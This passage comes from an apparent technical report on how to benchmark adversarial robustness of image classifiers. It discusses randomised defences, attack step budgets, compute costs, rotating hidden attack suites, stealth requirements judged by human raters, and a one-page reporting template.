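For a randomised defence, the rules must specify how many purifications go into each decision and how many attempts the attacker gets, since both choices can change the score greatly. Organisers should also run the attack once with the randomness switched off. If the attack still fails, Carlini and colleagues suspect a flaw in it before they conclude that the defence is robust.

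Saving the attack images makes rescoring much faster. For one slow purifier, Du and colleagues took 27 seconds per image to score saved images, compared with 13 minutes for a full evaluation.

A slow defence takes a lot of compute to attack, and this can be mistaken for robustness. If one purification takes a second, an attack with 100 steps and 20 noise draws per step needs 2,000 seconds per image for the forward passes alone. Attacking 256 images one after another on a single graphics card would take about six days. Brown and colleagues addressed this by requiring defences to process at least one image per minute on a P100 card. This limit is generous, and a benchmark could set a tighter one or list defences by speed.

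A fixed attack budget makes scores comparable but can stop the attack too early. Carlini and colleagues see few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, and they recommend doubling the number of steps until success stops rising. The benchmark could report accuracy both at a standard budget and at the point where more steps no longer help. Limits on queries are more realistic than limits on steps, because a deployed system can restrict queries.

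Equal compute doesn't make attacks equally strong, either. When Kaufmann and colleagues chose their attacks' settings by random search, with 1,000 trials per image, accuracy was still 74.1%, but gradient search reduced it to 7.2%.

Test settings can change a model's measured accuracy by several points even when no one has made a mistake. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) report 58.4% accuracy for a model in their own test and 65.2% for the same model when they approximated another team's test. The two tests used different distance limits, and the other team did not mention restarting its attacks from new random points.

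Running time limits how many attacks a benchmark can include. *RoBIC* (2021) rejects running a large set of attacks on every image as too slow, and proposes a few fast ones instead. *MultiRobustBench* was limited to CIFAR-10 because running 180 attacks per model takes so much computation. A suite for ImageNet would do better with four or five very different attacks run properly than with dozens run briefly.

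### Keeping the suite current

A fixed suite of attacks becomes less useful as defenders learn what it contains. Kaufmann and colleagues mention online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. Even when the attacks are hidden, each published score reveals a little about them, since a defender can submit many variants of a defence and keep the best.

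Organisers could replace some hidden attacks every year, release the retired ones for development, and rerun the older defences on the new set. Each score would then need a version number. Brown and colleagues planned to reuse earlier attack images, which takes less computation than rerunning the attacks. But those images were made to fool other models, so they only test transfer, and rerunning the attacks is a better test.

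### Whether viewers may notice

Fazlija and colleagues require that viewers not notice the change, but Brown and colleagues don't. A benchmark can report a score for each definition by having one group of judges label the images and another rate whether they look modified, which gives two versions of $v_{ik}$. On the same set of images, the score that requires stealth is never lower than the other, because the requirement can only reduce the number of attacks that count as successful.

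The stealth-required score is fair to the attacker only if some of the attacks tried to look natural. Otherwise a defence gets credit for garish pictures that a more careful attacker would not have submitted. A benchmark should report the label-only score as the main one, with the stealth-required score beside it.

### A one-page report

Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on their checklist. Such a defence could also satisfy this template, which mainly makes errors easier for others to find.

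| Field | What to state |
|---|---|
| Version | suite version, test date, release of the defence |
| Attacker | goal, knowledge, starting image, permitted changes, queries and attempts; whether viewers may notice and whether a forced refusal counts |
| Defender's knowledge | every attack used in training or tuning |
| System | backbone, size, training data, input cleaning, rule for combining random runs |
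| Clean results | accuracy and coverage, with and without the defence |
| Attacks | strengths, steps, restarts and noise draws; what the adaptive attack targets |
| Attack checks | effect of doubling the steps, of fixing the randomness, and of attacking a known broken defence |
| Main score | worst-case accuracy over valid images, number of photographs, 95% interval |
| Other scores | average, each attack separately, accuracy at several strengths |
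| Refusals | shares of attacked images answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined |
| Control | the same scores for the undefended backbone |
| Human checks | number of judges, exact question, rejection rates for attacked and clean images, score if stealth is required |
| Compute | hardware, seconds per image for the defence and for each attack |
| Outside attacks | number of teams, valid images found, resulting change in the score |
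| Files | code, weights, final attack images, results for each photograph |
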